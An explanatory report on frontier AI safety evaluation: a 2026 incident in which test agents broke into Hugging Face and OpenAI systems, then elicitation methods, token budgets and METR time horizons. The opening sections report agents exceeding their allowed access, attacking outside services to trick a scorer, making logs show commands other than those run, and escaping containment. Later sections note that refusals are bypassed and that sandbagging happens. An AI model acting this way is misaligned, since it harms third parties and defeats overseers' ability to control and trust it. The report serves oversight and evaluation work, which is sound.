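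Agents found ways to leave messages for one another on the server and to get online through it. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most of the activity came from the research model, and METR attributed about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

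The trouble started because some of the flaws in ExploitGym cannot be exploited, which its developers had not intended. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually working on a task with one of these flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

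METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver. That search does seem to explain some early steps, such as a break-in at another cloud platform on 9 July. METR's explanation fits the later attack better, because most of the agents already had their flags by then, and OpenAI agrees that worry about the scorer kept many of them going.

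METR's inquiry had serious limits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers objected that it covered only one week, that the investigators could not question the research model, and that OpenAI could redact the report. METR also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to look at more data, and METR says that, apart from redactions it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. These limits leave open how training produced such behaviour. They weaken the finding about motive less, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts in which agents wrote out their reasons, and the two accounts agree on most of the facts.

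The inquiry also gives testers a reason to distrust logs. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had made the log show one command while running another. These were all small trials that a reader could easily spot. Agents also altered some action logs they could access, but METR did not see them change the original transcripts.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents sending each other messages and using forbidden internet access during training, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt, which accidentally erased an earlier message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it in the ExploitGym tests. It later estimated that its current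 monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

With safeguards reduced, containment depends entirely on the environment. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

From 13 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a group of computers that supported the company's virtual machines. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after a security alert. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems three days earlier, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

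Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar failures, in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

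### OpenAI's pause and its containment rules

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules for training and testing. The company removed shared services that agents might exploit and cut back permanent access rights. It also required monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. When it raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

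About a month later, on 20 September, an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff needed another two and a half hours to end the run manually. This escape did far less harm than the one in July, but it was in some ways more worrying because the model kept running even though the monitoring had worked.

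OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other work in which those models used tools. It said this work would resume once it had validated its fixes and tested its defences with further attacks. It planned to start a new run with better alignment training rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

The rules that followed rely much more on keeping models offline. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the company's October announcement that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* extends the stronger containment to evaluations and describes how the company used its strongest models to attack it. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes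 and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses in defences built after two escapes suggests that there are more. OpenAI now has its models test the containment continually.

If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds. That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but the count starts only when someone gives the order. In September the alert took up to 15 minutes, so most of the delay in stopping an escaped agent may now come from noticing it.

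## Getting the agent's best performance

An agent that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to either the model or the way the testers set it up. A developer that mistakes a poor set-up for a weak model could release a dangerous system with too few safeguards, so a safety test has to estimate the most that a model can do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at that level.

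Guidelines from METR (2024) give several reasons to try to get an agent's best performance in testing. People who steal a model or download a published one can retrain it to do better. Users of a popular model will try far more approaches than any test team. A developer could also tune a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if an outside evaluator works to restore that ability.

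How much effort testers need to make depends on the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to match what the relevant attackers could do. A well-funded group might remove a model's safety training, while a less skilled one would rely on ready-made tools and known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). The forum also recommends leaving a margin, because people keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

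### Which version of the model to test

Refusals hide what a model is able to do, so testers start with a version without safeguards if they can get one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a version without production safeguards scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The launched version refuses to write such attacks even as a proof of concept, so anyone testing only that version would presumably have recorded many refusals and learned little about the danger.

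The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also disabled the cyber safeguards for its test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI warns that this does not reflect how they perform in public use, but it shows what they could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Getting past them takes no skill with some models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks but complied when AISI repeated the request.

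Testers also have to choose a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two snapshots of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The earlier snapshot completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6. With so few attempts, luck could explain that gap. But the later snapshot also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Some developers test a snapshot close to the final model, then use automated measurements to check that later training hasn't changed the model much. The Frontier Model Forum considers these measurements unreliable so far, so a careful developer would repeat its main tests on the model it intends to release.

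### How the harness changed Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features. The table shows the score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each thinking-effort setting, which controls how much private reasoning the model does before it acts.

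| Thinking effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

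The two harnesses differed in how much the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced an overlong record with a summary, a technique called compaction. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of its previous length.

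OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens overall, so the higher score did not come from more computation. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the adapter, which makes sense if the extra thinking mostly made up for lost memory. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. It may have put its working into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

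Both scores are valid, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models through one simple interface, and it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. A safety evaluator needs the adapter's score, because the two settings are ordinary options that OpenAI offers to developers, and an attacker could turn them on. If a policy had set a trigger score of 80%, a test using only the standard harness would have put the model far below it.

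The harness accounts for only part of Astra's progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used the adapter for Astra and the standard harness for Sol. When both models use the standard harness, Astra still leads by 62.7% to 7.8%.

Harness effects are often much smaller than the ARC-AGI-3 gap. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, scores changed only slightly. The ARC-AGI-3 gap was probably so large because OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning, which the standard harness removed.

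### Tools, prompts and thinking effort

METR's guidelines call for at least a command line, room for the model to reason in writing, and some way to handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Better tools can change what a task requires. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the agent wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare those predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Threat models usually need this combined measure because attackers also have access to computers.

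A prompt helps an agent most when it corrects a mistaken belief. Common failures on METR's list include agents saying they cannot use the internet when they can, and agents doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it. A few sentences about the available tools and the remaining budget may fix these failures, but general instructions won't give the model a skill it lacks.

More thinking effort does not always improve performance. With the adapter, Astra scored slightly higher at high effort than at maximum. Testers should try several effort settings on practice tasks and use the one that performs best.

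### Scores and token budgets

An agent that runs out of tokens just before reaching the answer scores zero, the same as one that was nowhere near it. To see how often this matters, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave frontier models much larger token budgets than usual. They counted a score as levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens by the end of the budget range.

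| Benchmark | Usual budget and raised budget | Average gain in points | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | For the two oldest models; mostly not for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | For most models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | No |
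| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | Yes, within the usual budget |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The software gains look small partly because testers already use large token budgets for software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. But on HealthBench, more tokens barely helped, even from a very small starting budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

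All ten models that AISI tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, and about 8% of the tasks were first solved between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Later gains therefore take more tokens. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds three points, the same gain from 50 million takes another 50 million.

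Tight token budgets also understate what agents can do, because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. AISI still kept the lower limit for tracking progress, because without that limit the models passed too many tasks for AISI to calculate this length. A fixed low budget can be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the most they can do.

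*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. AISI agrees that returns diminish, and its own results include clear plateaus. In practice, the two disagree about where the plateau lies. For recent models on cyber tasks, it often lies beyond the largest token budgets AISI has tried.

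Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure falls as a larger budget lets agents start to finish, then rises as more money goes to runs that will not succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits the ransomware gangs in the earlier example, who want cheap, repeatable attacks. When a single success would be a catastrophe, testers should keep raising the budget until the agent stops solving new tasks, because stopping at the lowest cost per success can miss the rare tasks that an agent solves only after a very long run.

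### The chance of success in repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one result does not change the chances of the next, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.1, the chance that it fails all k = 10 attempts is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who ran this agent once would probably see it fail, even though an attacker who ran it ten times would probably succeed.

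The formula holds for a single task, but not when p is an average over many tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. From that average, the formula predicts 96% within four attempts, but OpenAI reports 68.7%. The model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and more attempts help little with those it almost never solves. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four, so very few tasks were beyond it.

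An attacker can make many attempts when failures have little consequence and nobody notices them. Someone developing an attack on a web browser can install a copy at home and try all night, and a ransomware gang can move on to another company. The price of each run then matters a great deal. According to The Decoder, AISI's cost for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could buy 11 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. If both models had a 1% chance of success per run, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with Opus and would be almost certain to succeed with DeepSeek. A cheap model could therefore be more dangerous than a somewhat better but expensive one.

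In other cases, the first failure ends the attempt. A mistake inside a monitored network can alert defenders, who change the passwords and fix the vulnerability. A failed laboratory procedure may use up material that the attacker cannot replace. For these threats, the success rate on a single attempt is the better measure.

An attacker also has to know which attempt worked. Success is obvious when breaking into a server, but ten designs for a biological weapon, one of them sound, are much less useful to someone who can't tell which it is. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of this knowledge by letting agents resubmit answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the agents were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they weren't. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit, because an agent got credit if any of its answers was correct.

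They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about three points on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse. Short attempts are little use on a task that needs a long one, so testers should increase the length of each run before they increase the number of runs.

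### Several agents and extra training

Those ten attempts ran separately, so the comparison does not measure teamwork, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries. Different models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pairing a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out. Tests of each model alone would miss what the pair can do. If a realistic attacker could run a team of agents, testers should run one too.

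Fine-tuning on the kind of task in the threat model changes the model itself, which no prompt can do. The forum recommends considering it for models with their safeguards off but does not estimate how much it improves performance. Fine-tuning matters most for models that anyone can download or that a capable thief might steal. The training examples must not include the test tasks or their solutions.

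### When to stop improving the set-up

Testers could keep adjusting prompts and tools indefinitely. METR's guidelines include a stopping rule that relies on two separate sets of tasks. Testers improve the agent on a development set, then measure its performance on tasks they have not used for tuning.

Suppose an agent fails 20 practice runs on the simulated company network from the ransomware example. In eight, it stops to ask permission from a person who isn't there. METR would call this a spurious failure, because a small change would fix it on almost any task. In another five, the agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. This is a tradeoff, because telling it to hurry might help here but cause mistakes elsewhere. In the last seven, it finds a badly configured server but cannot work out how to exploit it. METR would treat this as a real failure because it has no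 obvious remedy, though testers should still try to fix it with better tools or training.

The testers fix all the spurious failures and work through the other main causes. They can stop when they have addressed every major type of failure, or when they have addressed the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. Then they run the held-out tasks and read the transcript of every failure. If a failure is spurious, they either fix the cause and run the task again or count the run as a success. They still count real failures as failures.

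AISI's Zero Energy test included a spurious failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 runs when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. AISI claims success in every completed run, which excludes the twelfth. This is fair because the interruption isn't evidence of what the model can do.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the model lacks the ability. When OpenAI first read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3, the model seemed slow and rather unintelligent, as ARC Prize had also found. It looked like a real failure until OpenAI noticed that the harness was deleting the model's reasoning. Testers therefore need to check what the model could see at each step as well as what it did. Sandbagging can also look like a lack of ability.

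METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. The limit of five causes is particularly arbitrary, since the sixth might hide a dangerous ability. METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score much further, and ideally to have another team try. The second team is the better safeguard, because people who have spent weeks on a set-up find it hard to notice its flaws.

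## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

Most agent tests report the percentage of tasks passed, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. The percentage also stops being useful once the best models pass nearly everything. METR's time horizon uses human working time instead, a scale that is easy to understand and has no fixed maximum. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

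### From human times to a curve

METR first hires professionals and times them on its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. Suppose three people finish the payments task described earlier, taking two, three and six hours, and a fourth gives up. METR drops the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the others, which is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or about 3.3 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get a reliable time this way for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

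The agent attempts each task six times, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and people decide whether to change the scores. Their decisions matter for disputed estimates such as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

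p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings needed to get from t to h. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the formula gives 1/2. METR's software finds the values of h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that ten variants of one puzzle don't count as ten independent results.

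Take an agent with h = 8 hours and b = 0.7. To find its 80% horizon, set p to 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1. The exponent b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must then equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98 doublings, and halving 8 hours 1.98 times leaves about 2 hours. The same formula gives the agent's chances on other tasks:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
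| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |
| 128 hours | 6% |

This agent's 99% horizon would be about five minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% figure, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the scorer wrongly failed one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

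### What the hours mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and does not directly measure how long an agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent could run for a week on easy work without having a long horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

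The contractors in METR's comparison see each task for the first time, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

A model's chance of success on an individual task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, an AI system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

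### The trend up to May 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using revised tasks, METR estimated that growth since 2023 had been faster, with a doubling time of 131 days. The table gives its January estimates for five models and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

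| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The choice of tasks affects these figures considerably. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 estimate by 57%, although the models had not changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

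The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and b is again 0.7. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass 50% of them, one with a 32-hour horizon 67%, and one with a 64-hour horizon 80%. With ten such tasks, the three agents would pass about five, seven and eight, and luck could easily produce differences of that size.

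Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Opus 4.6's measured horizon was already about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but decided that the forecast had been much too low. Agents had also done some very well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also suggested that METR might struggle to build similar software tasks hard enough to measure the models of late 2026.

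In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task took people about 30 hours. The chart showed that the model was near or past the top of the usable scale, but not how far past.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over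 threefold at the old seven-month doubling time.

The new tasks raised the maximum task length that could be measured, but made the measurements less precise. Most of the times for humans to complete them are experts' estimates, so the headline figure of a working week depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

Models did worse on the tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's explanation that developers have improved models at coding and maths through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Automatic checks are harder to set up for work such as choosing a research direction.

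METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These judgements can both be true if the bar is somewhat lower than the standard an evaluation must meet for a researcher to use it. The evidence does not establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly where nobody can check the answer. METR has too few judgement tasks to calculate a rate of improvement, and moving from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in one year is not obviously slow. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

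### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 older tasks. They fitted a more flexible curve to the data and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

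The two statisticians tested their curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. The curve predicted better than a refined version of METR's method on all twelve measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the flat stretch mainly affects models that are now years old. They also scored each model's ability without using hours, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's chart almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general software ability even where its labels in hours are slightly off.

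But their result does weaken forecasts, because nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and difficulty stays a straight line for tasks that take people a month or a year. If there is another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with human time, horizons could rise sharply while ability rises only modestly. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and treats the curve as a convenient summary. In its view, a horizon depends on which people supplied the times and which tasks the testers chose, and it does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units like degrees Celsius.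 That is a strong reason to distrust claims about how big a leap a new model is, but it matters less to a safety evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do one particular dangerous job.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each human completion time as exact, though it may come from two or three people or from one expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

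Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less, because an error that changes every time by the same factor cancels out. If every human time were doubled, every model's horizon would double too, and the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks would change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to check. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and METR has underestimated the growth in time horizons. METR has also timed people on few of the long tasks, so it relies more on estimates for them. If experts tend to misjudge how long these tasks take, the error would mostly affect the newest models, whose horizons matter most for safety.

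METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are biased in both directions. METR counts only successful attempts, which leaves out the people who struggled most, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work regularly. These errors may partly cancel, but nobody has measured both well enough to know.

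### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs and come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to span several orders of magnitude.

AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own staff's work, which look much less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed without help 46% of the time on OpenAI research tasks that take two to four hours. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore roughly two to four hours or a little less. Results depend heavily on the type of work, as agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

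The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal figures with what METR's chart would imply for the same models. Faisal gives the internal 80% horizons as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The chart would imply roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam, an author and investor, also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

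Those ratios are less reliable than they look. METR had not measured the models in question, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Any error in that conversion also makes the ratios wrong. Critics have also pointed out to Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose the earlier agent, with an 8-hour horizon and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, is given jobs of which 15%, at every length, cannot be done by anyone. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. According to the formula, it can do that only on tasks of up to about half an hour. Its 80% horizon has fallen to a quarter of what it was, even though the agent is as capable as before. Missing information or vague instructions would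 have a similar effect.

OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. If the 46% and the 16 minutes describe the same kind of work, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and many short tasks must be failing for reasons other than length. This doesn't rule out a real gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models do less well on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two posts are compatible because the announcement covered well-defined tasks under human direction.

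The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, and the index reports the share of projects that pass, without converting it into hours. Human judges can reject work that is ugly, incomplete or subtly wrong in ways that no scoring program would catch, which makes the index a better guide to whether an agent could replace a paid worker. But judging is slow, and people may disagree about quality. It is also impossible to tell from a low pass rate alone whether the projects were too long for the agent or needed a skill it lacked, such as drawing.

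In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its own Capabilities Index, so a leading benchmark score evidently does not guarantee acceptable work.

For safety purposes, the better measure depends on the threat. An agent breaking into a server can tell whether it got in, and its code doesn't have to be well written. This is much like a METR task, so the longer horizons are more relevant. Running a research programme involves unclear goals and results that take months to judge, so the companies' internal figures are more relevant there.

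### Using a horizon in a threshold decision

How dangerous a given time horizon is depends on how long the attack takes and what success rate the attacker needs. In the ransomware example, a break-in takes a skilled person a 40-hour week, and a 5% success rate is enough. If b is 0.7, an agent succeeds 5% of the time on tasks about 18 times as long as its 50% horizon, so a horizon of just over two hours would be enough for the gangs. An attacker with only one chance might want a 95% chance of success, which would require a horizon of about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

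Both figures come from extending the curve well beyond the range where testers have good data. They also depend on the assumption that hacking a company is as hard as METR's average task of the same length. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent can break into a company's systems should test that directly.

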